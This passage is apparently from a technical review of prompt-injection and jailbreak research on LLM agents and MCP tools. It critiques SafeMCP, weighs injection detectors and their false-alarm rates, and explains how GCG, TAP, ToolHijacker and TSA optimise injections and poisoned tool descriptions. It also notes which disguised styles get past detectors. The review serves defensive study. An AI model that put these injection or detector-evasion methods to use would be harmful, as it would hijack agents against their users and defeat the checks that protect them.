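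In either case, the experiment tests whether AutoDAN's prompts transfer between models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, transfer depended heavily on the model used for the search, so a weak result for AutoDAN in SafeMCP could reflect a poor choice of that model.

The results across models suggest that AutoDAN's search didn't run on the target models, even where it could have. Anyone can read the probabilities of the three open Qwen models, so AutoDAN should have had its best chance there. It averaged 22% on them, while direct injection averaged 44%. On the five closed models, AutoDAN averaged 22% and direct injection 19%. If the search had run on each Qwen model, one would expect AutoDAN to do better relative to direct injection on those models than on the closed ones.

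Even a search on the right model might have optimised the prompts for a chatbot rather than an agent. AutoDAN favours prompts that make a chatbot open its reply with agreement. An agent that has just read search results will often produce a tool call next, and it receives the prompt among product listings, under a different role marker. The paper doesn't mention adjusting for these differences.

The examples in the appendix raise similar doubts about two other methods. One example has ReNeLLM's usual form, an unfinished story for the model to complete, but it contains a refusal where the reworded request should be. Presumably, the model doing the rewording refused, and the program pasted its refusal into the story. Ding and colleagues designed ReNeLLM with a check that should discard such failures. One example can't show how often this happened, but every such prompt would have lowered ReNeLLM's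 success rate for reasons unrelated to the agent.

Two more examples contain only an encoded request. Yuan and colleagues designed CipherChat to first teach the model the cipher with an explanation and examples. An agent that finds a bare string of numbers in its search results has little reason to decode it or answer it. On Qwen2.5-32B, CipherChat never succeeded in either position.

A separate test had a similar outcome. In *PAIR transfers, CipherChat does not*, Corrêa, Bunn and colleagues put an adapted CipherChat and PAIR into MCP tool responses. PAIR uses an attacking model to repeatedly revise the injected instruction based on feedback. As the title indicates, only PAIR transferred. One plausible reason is that PAIR revises its text, whereas the prompts in SafeMCP seem to have been fixed in advance.

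### Damage to the user's task

Attacks can also do harm by interfering with the user's task. The paper treats the RAL figures in two ways, and how badly the attacks interfered depends on what those figures mean.

Fang and colleagues report that direct injection caused an RAL of 0.25 on smaller models and higher values on stronger ones, and they present this as evidence that the attack obstructs the agent. RAL here sounds like a loss, where higher is worse. But they also report that RAL decreased under their defence, and explain that the defence sometimes threw away information the agent needed. That only makes sense if RAL is the accuracy the agent kept, where higher is better.

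RAL probably measures the share of accuracy a model keeps, since both the definition and the discussion of the defence favour that reading. Under direct injection, o3-mini has an RAL of 0.25 and Qwen3-32B has one of 0.85, which would mean that o3-mini kept 25% of its accuracy and Qwen3-32B kept 85%. If RAL instead measures the share of accuracy lost, the ranking of the models reverses.

The average damage was large under either meaning of RAL. Direct injection's RAL averages 0.575 over the eight models, so the agents lost either 42.5% or 57.5% of their accuracy. AutoDAN's average is similar, at 0.54. There was no condition with harmless inserted text, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from agents obeying the injection. A long irrelevant passage in a tool response might distract an agent regardless of what instructions the passage contains.

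Some numbers in the discussion also differ from the table. The discussion gives GPT-4o an RAL of 0.63 under direct injection, but the table has 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini. The discussion also gives 0.25 for both o3-mini and Qwen3-14B, but the table has 0.34 for Qwen3-14B.

### Active defence

SafeMCP has two kinds of defence. Passive defences try to keep malicious services away from the agent, either with a list of approved services or by identifying malicious ones while the agent works. Active defences let the agent use a service but clean the responses first. GPT-4o-mini reads each one, extracts the useful information and leaves out anything malicious, and the agent sees only this new version.

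Fang and colleagues tested the active defence against every attack except AutoDAN, using agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-14B and Doubao. It generally reduced both the success rate and the harm rate for all three models. One would expect this if an attack depends on exact wording or an elaborate fictional frame, since a summary is unlikely to preserve either.

The agents also became less accurate on their own tasks, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed to extract the useful part of a response and sometimes refused to help at all. To buy the navy shorts, the agent needs the exact name, size, colour and price of each product on the page. If a summary omits the sizes, the agent can't complete the task, and if GPT-4o-mini refuses, the agent has no products to choose from. Mia and colleagues later found a comparable trade-off when they paraphrased users' prompts to a chatbot.

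The paper reports the downside of cleaning tool responses only for runs under attack. The downside in ordinary use matters more, because a deployed agent would have to clean every response, and the great majority contain no attack.

The design cleans only tool responses, so a malicious instruction in a tool's description would still reach the agent. The model doing the cleaning also has to read the injected text. The jailbreak methods gained most over direct injection on GPT-4o-mini, so an attack written for the cleaner might get through, perhaps by making the planted request look like the useful part.

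### What the pilot established

Despite these problems, one result is solid evidence that whoever writes a tool's text can jailbreak an agent without the user wanting it. Each of the eight agents, under at least one of the six attacks, produced text that the moderation service flagged in at least 26% of trials, even though users had asked only for harmless tasks such as crafting flint and steel. Direct injection was enough to get flagged text from all eight models, which suggests that the agents' readiness to follow tool text mattered more than any trick in the wording.

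Fang and colleagues argue that progress on chatbot safety won't carry over directly to agents, because an agent has to recognise malicious intent in exchanges between several parties, which is harder than refusing a plainly harmful request. They use their results to answer people who expect the problem to fade as models improve, and cite Yann LeCun's comparison with jet engines, in which a better turbojet is also a safer one.

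That may be true, but their data suggest the opposite. The five jailbreak methods succeeded on average 20% of the time on GPT-4o and 40% on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and 16% on o1 compared with 27% on o3-mini. Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 tests showed that some, but not all, newer models are much more resistant.

The jailbreak methods had a clearer advantage in avoiding detection. The three language models that Fang and colleagues used as detectors caught every direct injection but missed some of the disguised ones.

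## 2025 to 2026: a second model disguises the injection from detectors

SafeMCP's jailbreak methods disguise a request mainly so that a model will comply with it. The framework also includes what Fang and colleagues call prompt fusion, in which an auxiliary language model hides the injected text to make it harder to detect.

Disguising the injection should help an attacker because a detector, whether a trained classifier or a prompted model, relies on features that separate attacks from ordinary text. In published attacks, these include commands to drop earlier instructions, sentences addressed to the model, and abrupt changes of subject or style. For example, an order to write "marmalade" stands out from the sizes and prices in a page of search results for gym shorts. Text that resembles its surroundings has fewer of these features, so the detector has less evidence of an attack.

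Disguising an injection can also make it less effective, because the agent still has to recognize the instruction and follow it. In tests on chatbots, Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced jailbreaks got past filters but worked less often on the model.

SafeMCP doesn't show how well prompt fusion works. Fang and colleagues report no results for fusion alone and don't compare the same injections with and without it, which would be needed to measure its effect. They also don't say whether the main experiments used fusion. None of the four attacks printed in the appendix (a nested story, an unfinished story and two encoded strings) is blended into a product listing or a tool description.

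### SafeMCP's detection test

Fang and colleagues tested whether five detectors could spot direct injections and all of the five jailbreak methods except AutoDAN. Three of the detectors were general models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-14B and Doubao) that had to answer yes or no when asked whether a service was malicious. The other two were Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service.

The three general models and Llama Guard caught every direct injection, but some disguised attacks got past the general models. Neither Llama Guard nor the moderation service was reliable overall, and the moderation service did worse.

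Xin and colleagues' chatbot tests suggest how large that difference can be. Among prompts written to attack Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Guard flagged 89% of those from ReNeLLM, 87% from DeepInception and 56% from CodeChameleon. The moderation service flagged 42%, 73% and 5%, respectively. Those prompts were chat messages, so the rates may differ for injections in tool text.

SafeMCP's test shows that detectors can miss a harmful request that is encoded or placed inside a story. It provides little evidence about text that blends in, which prompt fusion is meant to produce. Anyone skimming a page of gym shorts would immediately notice CipherChat's long row of numbers, even without knowing what it meant.

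The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, the share of harmless text that a detector flags. A model that answered yes every time would also have caught 100% of the direct injections. In *MCP-Guard*, Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested SafeMCP's filter on both malicious and harmless tool descriptions. They describe the filter as a list of approved services and some pattern rules, followed by Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service. It caught 98% of the attacks, but only 67% of its alerts were correct. Given the mix of descriptions in their data, it must have flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

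### Why content moderation is a poor test for injection

Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service are content moderation tools, which look for harmful subject matter such as violence or hatred. They are poor detectors of injection because an injected instruction can be harmless in its wording, such as one to add marmalade to an order. The moderation service was a poor measure of attack success for the same reason. These tools can also flag text that contains no injection, such as a news report about a murder.

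SafeMCP's tests were unusually favorable to content moderation because the injected requests were for forbidden content. Moderation would probably do worse against injections that ask the agent to send an email or make a payment.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compared both kinds of detector on 3,918 prompts, about half of them injections. A small version of Llama Guard caught 42% of the injections, while a classifier that the security company ProtectAI trained on injections caught 86%. On a separate set of 1,472 harmless prompts that resembled attacks, their false-alarm rates were similar, at 18% and 22%.

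*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows another way that the two tasks can get mixed up. Google prompted ShieldGemma, a content moderation model, to find injections in retrieved data. The harmless examples in the test were spam emails, which the paper says probably overlapped with material from ShieldGemma's safety training. Spam is unwelcome, but it is an injection only if it tries to direct the model.

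### Classifiers trained on injections

A classifier trained on labelled injections can learn to recognise topics as well as instructions. The best one that Shire and Kim trained caught at least 95.8% of each of six types of attack and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections that mentioned subjects such as security or system prompts, so someone asking how prompt injection works might well have their question blocked.

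Adjusting the classifier's threshold (the score above which it flags a text) didn't solve this. In one training run, about 95% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts scored either below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the mistakes were confident. Adding harmless security-related examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written to the same guidelines, but many remained on the prompts from public collections. When Shire and Kim reformatted some of the harmless prompts, for instance by wrapping them in JSON (a data format that many tools return), the classifier flagged 81% of them. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use. Their attacker also couldn't adapt to the detector.

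A detector for agents mostly has to classify tool responses, which look very different from chat prompts. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors on tool responses from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Both benchmarks include the correct tool calls for each task, so a program can replay them without running an agent and collect responses that contain no attack. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls, and counted any response that changed as injected.

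Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in each test. The table shows the share of injections that six of the detectors then caught, and the share caught by two general models that Liu prompted to act as judges. The last column is for BIPIA, an older test set of attacks planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
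|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard is by far the best detector on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its published training data explains the difference, since it includes 1,116 BIPIA texts with the surrounding emails, tables and code. The data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu used all 62 in the τ-bench test, and PIGuard did no better on the 53 in its training data (52.1%) than on the other nine (55.8%).

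The developers of Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, trained it partly on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the relevant training data and found no copies of the attacks used in the tests. Detection seems to depend on whether the detector's training texts had the same form as the texts it checks. If so, disguised injections could evade even detectors trained extensively on the underlying attacks, because the disguise changes the form.

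At their default thresholds, several detectors flagged far too many harmless responses. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of those in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. It gave the highest possible score to a message confirming that the user's password had been updated. Formatting caused many of these errors. On another set of AgentDojo responses, removing the field names cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly affected how many attacks it caught.

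A team choosing a detector can at least measure false alarms on its own agent's tool responses before deployment. Liu found that detectors with high false-alarm rates on one agent benchmark tended to have them on the other too, but their success at catching attacks was much less consistent between benchmarks.

### Comparing tool text with the user's task

The general models in SafeMCP's test had to decide whether a service was malicious. Liu gave the two judges in the table more information, showing each one the user's request along with a tool response. Each judge had to decide whether the response tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for.

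This is closer to the right question because the same instruction can be part of the job or an injection, depending on the request, as Chang and colleagues' example of the completed report showed. A detector that reads only the tool text can't tell which it is. The comparison also doesn't depend on style, so it should be harder to defeat by making an injection blend in.

The judges did worse than the best classifiers, catching between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks. Both judges are small models from 2024, and a current frontier model might do considerably better. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught more than 60% of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the model answered the user's own question, possibly because Liu's instructions to the judges focused on actions.

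Nearly every detector in Liu's study missed most injections that asked for a harmless, unrelated task, such as adding "marmalade" to a summary. PIGuard, whose advantage came from its training, caught 93% of these in BIPIA. The next best caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%. These injections do little damage, but an agent that follows them may also follow harmful ones.

Detectors also can't compare every kind of tool text with the user's task, because a program that scans a tool's description at installation has no user request to work with.

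### Scanning descriptions and splitting up long text

MCP-Guard, built by Xing and colleagues, checks tool descriptions in three stages. Pattern rules catch obvious attacks in about two milliseconds, a classifier examines what is left, and a general model gives a verdict of safe, unsafe or unsure. If the verdict is unsure, MCP-Guard uses the classifier's score.

Xing and colleagues tested it on 432 attacks and about 620 harmless descriptions. The counts of false alarms below follow from the percentages they report:

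| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard, pattern rules only | 38.9% | 4 |
| MCP-Guard, classifier only | 93.5% | 14 |
| MCP-Guard, all stages with GPT-4o-mini | 99.5% | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 97.0% | 36 |
| MCP-Scan | 85.6% | 1 |

MCP-Scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs, missed about one attack in seven but hardly ever raised a false alarm. The full version of MCP-Guard caught almost every attack, though GPT-4o-mini came close by itself. The comparison favours MCP-Guard because its classifier was trained on the other 80% of the same collection. Xing and colleagues didn't test an attacker who could adapt to any of these systems.

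Detectors can also miss a short attack surrounded by ordinary text in a long tool response. In *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, Shavit (2026) tries to solve this with a detector called RLM-JB. It decodes anything that looks encoded, splits the text into overlapping pieces, has a model check each piece and combines the results, which can reveal an attack spread over several pieces.

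Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, tested RLM-JB on 400 AutoDAN-style attacks and 200 harmless prompts written by a language model. RLM-JB caught 98.0% of the attacks and flagged four harmless prompts (2.0%) when it used GPT-5.2 as the checker. GPT-5.2 caught only 59.6% of the attacks when it read each text in one pass.

That improvement may not be as large as it looks. For GPT-5.2 alone, Shavit reports a false-alarm rate of 1.67% and a precision of 100%, which can't both be right because 100% precision means that no alert was false. RLM-JB also took up to three times as long, and Shavit didn't test it against an attacker who tried to evade it.

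### What a 1% false-alarm rate means in use

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that even a modest false-alarm rate can make a detector unusable, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. At a rate of 1%, a detector wrongly flags about one in every 100 harmless inputs.

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tool responses, ten of which contain an injection. Its detector has a recall of 95%, which means it catches 95% of injections, and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The expected numbers of alerts are:

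true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

Only 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7% of the alerts are real. Someone who reviews them all will read about ten harmless responses for every injected one, and may stop reading carefully.

Lower recall doesn't reduce the number of false alerts. It only means that the same work uncovers fewer attacks. Here is the same calculation with three of the recall figures that Liu measured on AgentDojo:

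| Recall | Injections caught | Injections missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (example above) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| 82.2% (Horizon-Labs) | 8.2 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 7.6% |
| 57.4% (Qwen judge) | 5.7 | 4.3 | 99.9 | 5.4% |
| 2.1% (PIGuard) | 0.2 | 9.8 | 99.9 | 0.2% |

A detector with 95% recall would have to lower its false-alarm rate to about 0.1% for half of its alerts to be real. Confirming a rate that low takes thousands of harmless examples. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless responses at its default threshold, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 0.9%.

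False alarms also add up within a task. If a task involves ten tool responses, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. An agent that stops at every alert would fail nearly one harmless task in ten. False alarms add up less for tool descriptions, because a client only needs to scan them when they are new or have changed.

Sending the flagged responses to a slower model or to a person can reduce the burden. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about nine injections and one harmless response would remain from the 109 alerts. Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent. Several of Shire and Kim's classifiers, for example, had trouble with the same kind of security-related prompt.

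### Natural-sounding injections and attackers who adapt

All the accuracy figures so far come from fixed sets of attacks. Liu therefore describes the detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who knew which detector was in use could lower them.

Two attack studies suggest that injections can succeed without looking like attacks. Chen and colleagues reported in *TopicAttack* (2025) that injections that fitted smoothly into the surrounding text usually worked, even on models with defences. Dai and colleagues found that GRAFT, their method for poisoning tool descriptions, often succeeded, while five filters detected few of the poisoned descriptions.

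Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested the pattern rules of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three outside collections. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections without such phrases. Prompt fusion would probably exploit this weakness, though it didn't produce the attacks tested here.

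Another part of prompt-shield looks for changes in writing style within a document, which might indicate text by a different author. It had a perfect score on the artificial examples that Munirathinam created for it. Munirathinam then used a language model to help generate 50 business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. The style detector found none of the 30. Combined with pattern rules and a third method, it found 22 and falsely flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. The two test sets differ in more than how well the injections blend in, so the style detector's drop in performance can't be attributed to disguise alone. Still, the results show that a perfect score on examples created for a detector may not predict how well it works on other documents.

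Munirathinam also tested the third method, which compares text with known attacks while allowing for substituted words, against an attacker who knew how it worked. The method caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none after the attacker revised them. The paper cites two larger studies from 2025 with similar results. Zhan and co-authors got past eight published defences against indirect injection, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and co-authors reported success rates mostly above 90% against twelve defences.

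*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* also warns that an attacker could write text to manipulate the detector, and describes an alternative classifier that never reads the retrieved data. An attacker can't directly influence that classifier, but it also can't examine the injected text.

Combining different detectors may make it harder for attackers to adapt. In another of Munirathinam's tests, 20 attacks revised to evade the style detector all did so, but the full set of detectors caught every one. Without the trained classifier, the remaining detectors caught 14. However, the attacker had targeted only the style detector, and one who could test against the whole set would be much harder to stop.

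## 2025 to 2026: testing whether jailbreak optimisation works on agents

The AutoDAN prompts in SafeMCP seem to have come from a search on another model, so Fang and colleagues' results provide little evidence about what an attacker could achieve by optimising an injection on the agent itself.

In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues tested this by adapting two other jailbreak methods to agents. On a small open model, both worked much better than a plain instruction. But the better one succeeded in fewer than 5% of runs on GPT-5, and text optimised on the small model mostly failed on models from other companies. Attacks that optimise tool descriptions have transferred better, though usually with an easier goal.

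### The optimisation problem

Hofer and colleagues divide the agent's context into two parts. The attacker can't change x_fixed, which includes the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions, but does control the injected text, x_adv. A function C combines them, for instance by placing the injected text in the body of an email that the agent will read. If y* is the output the attacker wants, the best injection is the one that makes y* most probable:

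x_adv* = arg max P(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv))

An attacker who knows the user's exact request can solve this for one task. Otherwise, the attacker can look for a universal injection by adding up the probabilities over k sample tasks, each with its own context and target output:

x_adv* = arg max [P(y*₁ | C(x_fixed,₁, x_adv)) + … + P(y*_k | C(x_fixed,_k, x_adv))]

In practice, their universal token search minimises the average loss, −log P, which can favour a different injection from the one with the highest sum of probabilities. Suppose an attacker wants the agent to create a calendar event called "marmalade" during each of three sample tasks. Injection A gives the target output a probability of 0.9 on two tasks and 0.001 on the third, while injection B gives it 0.5 on all three. A has the higher sum, 1.80 compared with 1.50. But B has the lower average loss, 0.69 compared with 2.37, because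 −log P is very large for A's near-certain failure on the third task.

### Why an agent is a harder target

A jailbreak often succeeds once the chatbot begins its reply by agreeing, but for an injection to succeed, the agent has to call the tool the attacker wants with the right arguments, sometimes after several other calls. The agent also reads the injection while working on the user's request, which already gives it a sensible next step.

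Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Agent Against Agent* that a jailbreak strategy depends mainly on the harmful request, whereas an injection has to suit both the attacker's goal and the user's task.

The target output is also harder to choose. An exact tool call is long, and one misplaced character can break it. Hofer and colleagues instead targeted a sentence in which the agent agrees to act, such as "I will create an event called marmalade". This worked better than targeting the call in a smaller test, although an agent can write such a sentence and then fail to create the event.

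The agent's context helps the attacker somewhat because it already contains the tool definitions and the format for calling them, so the injection doesn't have to explain how to carry out the action.

### GCG and TAP on 80 task pairs

The study's white-box method was GCG, which tends to produce gibberish. It placed 15 adjustable tokens before a plain statement of the attacker's goal and 15 after it. At each of 800 steps, it used gradients to propose replacement tokens, tried 256 candidates and kept the best.

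The black-box method was TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). An attacker model writes several injections, the agent runs with each one, and a judge model scores the agent's first response from 1 to 10 on how closely it seems to follow the attacker's goal. The attacker model then revises the best-scoring injections, for up to five rounds in this study. In the main tests, GPT-5 was the attacker model and GPT-5-mini was the judge.

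Hofer and colleagues didn't test AutoDAN because they see it as a different search strategy within the same general class of attack.

The evaluation paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four applications, giving 80 pairs. Each method ran four times with different random seeds, and each resulting injection was tested six times. AgentDojo's code checked whether the attacker's action had taken place.

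| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | Below 1% (transferred) |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Below 1% (transferred) |
| TAP, one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Attackers can't run GCG on GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't release its weights, so those figures are for injections optimised on open models.

On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in Slack, about 20% in Banking and almost never in the other two applications, for an overall rate of roughly 11%. GCG about doubled that rate and TAP quadrupled it. That is a much clearer gain over direct injection than the jailbreak methods had in SafeMCP.

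Universal injections did as well as those written for a single task. Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimising over many tasks helps the search avoid shallow local optima.

GPT-5 looks less secure when measured by the share of task pairs on which an attack worked at least once. Universal TAP succeeded in 4.7% of runs but worked at least once on 30.0% of pairs, compared with about 14% for TAP aimed at one task. These shares must include the repeated tests, because with four runs per pair, a 4.7% success rate means the attack could have succeeded on at most 18.8% of pairs. If all pairs were equally vulnerable, 24 runs per pair would have produced at least one success on about 68% of them, so GPT-5's failures were concentrated in some pairs. An attacker with one attempt can expect a success rate near 4.7%, but one who can keep sending emails may do much better on a vulnerable task.

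### Gradients, attacker models and a lenient judge

Gradients may have contributed nothing to GCG's success. On the Slack and Workspace tasks, a version that proposed replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time, versus about 25% for standard GCG. The rest of the program was the same, so the random version could still compare candidates by their loss. It may therefore work for an attacker who can see a model's output probabilities but can't compute gradients, the same access AutoDAN needs.

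TAP's results depended on the attacker model, especially for universal injections:

| Target and type of injection | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, one task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, universal TAP did less than half as well on Qwen3-4B as universal GCG. TAP's advantage over GCG came partly from having a strong model write the text, so it does not show that black-box methods are generally better than white-box ones. Because of their safety training, attacker models also sometimes refused to write injections or wrote ones that warned the agent not to trust them.

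TAP did well despite a poor judge. On Qwen3-4B, the judge identified every attack that AgentDojo counted as successful, but only 52.3% of the attacks it labelled successful had succeeded. Given its overall accuracy of 53.1%, it must have labelled about 98% of the attacks successful. The search had probably already selected injections that the judge rated highly, which would make the judge look worse. On GPT-5, the judge's accuracy was 85.9%, mainly because most attacks failed and it correctly rejected them, but only 29.4% of the attacks it labelled successful had succeeded.

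These errors don't affect the published success rates, which come from AgentDojo's checks. But they caused TAP to revise the wrong injections much of the time, so a better judge could make the attack more effective.

Different kinds of text also worked on the two models. Commands that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, while GPT-5 usually ignored them. The injections that worked on GPT-5 presented the attacker's action as normal document content or as a step that the user's task required. A detector that looks for commands to override earlier instructions would probably miss these injections. Many attacks on GPT-5 failed because it asked for more details before acting.

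### Transfer to other tasks and models

To test transfer across tasks, Hofer and colleagues optimised universal injections on 18 pairs from Workspace, Banking and Slack, leaving out Travel. TAP's injections remained nearly as effective against Qwen3-4B on travel tasks. Their success rate on those tasks averaged about 21% across Qwen3-4B and GPT-5. It was zero on GPT-5, which implies about 42% on Qwen3-4B.

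On GPT-5, the universal injections worked at least as well on new combinations of tasks in the three training applications as on the combinations used for training, but they never worked on Travel. GCG's injections lost more of their effect on unfamiliar tasks than TAP's did.

For transfer between models, the study took GCG injections that had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven others. This test used 20 task pairs, and the selection explains why the rates on Qwen3-4B are higher here than in the main results:

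| Model | Optimised for one task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used for the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the injections kept much of their effect on models more than 50 times larger. Universal injections kept a larger share than those written for one task (76% compared with 40% on Qwen3-32B). The optimised tokens may not explain all of this transfer, because every GCG injection also states the attacker's goal in plain words, which alone might have worked on some of these pairs.

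Hofer and colleagues conclude that transfer depends more on model family than on size. Their comparison can't fully establish this, because every model they tested from another family was commercial and may have been trained more heavily against injection. They didn't test the same text on, for example, a small open model from Meta.

*InjecMEM* (2026) used GCG to optimise text that an agent stores in its memory. It found limited transfer between model families in tests that included open Mistral and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. To improve transfer, it proposed optimising one text on several models at once. Hofer and colleagues used only one source model and say that joint optimisation might improve their transfer results too.

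### What this implies for AutoDAN

GCG's results suggest that an AutoDAN prompt optimised for one company's model could lose most of its benefit on another's, even without the change from chatbot to agent.

AutoDAN's prompts might transfer better than GCG's because they are readable, but readable text can fail to transfer. Hofer and colleagues cite a public red-teaming competition in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model.

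AutoDAN's weak results in SafeMCP are therefore unsurprising if its prompts did come from a search on another model.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, used AutoDAN against a perplexity filter on an agent's tool responses. They chose Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' token-by-token version because Liu and colleagues' genetic search adapted poorly to injection. They suspect that the genetic search would have to vary a much longer passage to make progress, because an agent's context is much longer than a chat prompt.

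Token search was more successful in this study than in the AgentDojo experiments. Zhan and colleagues tested two small open models on 100 InjecAgent cases and reported success rates above 50% against eight defences, mostly with GCG. The original injections had worked only 9% of the time on the Llama 3 agent with no defence. The difference may come partly from the scoring, because InjecAgent checks only the agent's next one or two outputs, which gives the agent fewer chances to return to the user's task.

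### Optimised tool descriptions

Attackers who optimise tool descriptions often want the agent to choose their tool over others that do the same job. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) presented one such attack, ToolHijacker, in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*.

An agent with a large library of tools often chooses one in two steps. A retrieval program finds the k descriptions that best match the request, and the model then picks one of them. The attacker's description has to be retrieved and then picked. Shi and colleagues use the term "no-box" for a setting in which the attacker can't query the agent and doesn't know the user's exact request or which other tools are installed.

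The attacker therefore builds an imitation of the agent with a "shadow" model E′, a set of sample tools D′ and m sample requests, q₁ to q_m. The aim is to find the description d that wins most often:

maximise (1/m) × Σ 1[E′(qᵢ, Top-k(qᵢ; D′ ∪ {d})) = d]

The term in square brackets is 1 if the shadow model picks the attacker's tool for request qᵢ and 0 otherwise. If the model picks a malicious weather tool for four of five sample questions about tomorrow's weather, the tool scores 4/5 = 0.8.

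ToolHijacker optimises part of a tool's description for retrieval and part for selection. One version uses gradients, and the other has a language model revise the text in a tree search much like TAP's. Both parts matter. In one test of the gradient-free version, a description with only the retrieval part always reached the model, but the model picked the tool 5% of the time. With both parts, the model picked it 99% of the time.

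The main tests used seven tasks for each of two tool libraries, with each task phrased in 100 ways. When the gradient-free version of the attack used Llama 3.3 70B as the shadow model, GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool 96.4% of the time from a library of 199 tools and 85.1% of the time from one of 9,650. This version's lowest success rate on any of eight models was 77.6%. When the attack was only a plain instruction to choose the tool, GPT-4o chose it 4.1% of the time from the smaller library and 27.4% of the time from the larger one.

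The attack transferred well from the shadow model to the targets. On one task, Shi and colleagues compared four Llama models as the shadow model, and the average success rate over the eight targets stayed between 94.8% and 97.3%.

The attack's goal, getting the agent to choose the attacker's tool, probably explains much of the contrast with GCG's transfer results. An agent has to choose some tool, and the attacker describes theirs as doing exactly what the user wants, so choosing it doesn't conflict with the user's task. The models were also from 2024 or earlier. Choosing the tool does no harm by itself, and any damage depends on what the tool's code does or on what else the attacker has put in its description or responses.

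A newer attack, TSA, has the same goal but uses descriptions that look ordinary. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) have a language model repeatedly revise a copy of a benign tool's description, using a stand-in agent's choices as feedback. The attack got agents to pick the wrong tool 83.2% of the time on average over three sets of tasks. It succeeded up to 92.1% of the time on GPT-5, which was not used in the optimisation and had resisted nearly all of Hofer and colleagues' injections. Five detectors of malicious tools flagged at most 4.25% of the descriptions.

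### Automated red-teaming with MCP tools

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. *Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2025) presents AutoMalTool, which turns benign MCP tools into malicious ones by rewriting their descriptions.

AutoMalTool is designed to make the agent either call the tool with wrong arguments, such as a different stock to buy, or misread a correct result. It uses language models to invent a plausible user request, write a tool description, check whether the description looks malicious, test it on a simulated agent and revise it if necessary.

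The researchers started from 53 tools in three server packages. AutoMalTool generated a malicious tool about 85% of the time, which seems to mean that the description passed the system's own checks. On two real agents, Claude Desktop and Cline, the effective success rate was 35.3%. A revised paper by He and colleagues, accepted by a journal in May 2026, adds Cursor and Windsurf and reports a rate of 34.2%. Testing on the simulated agent evidently greatly overstated how well the attacks worked.

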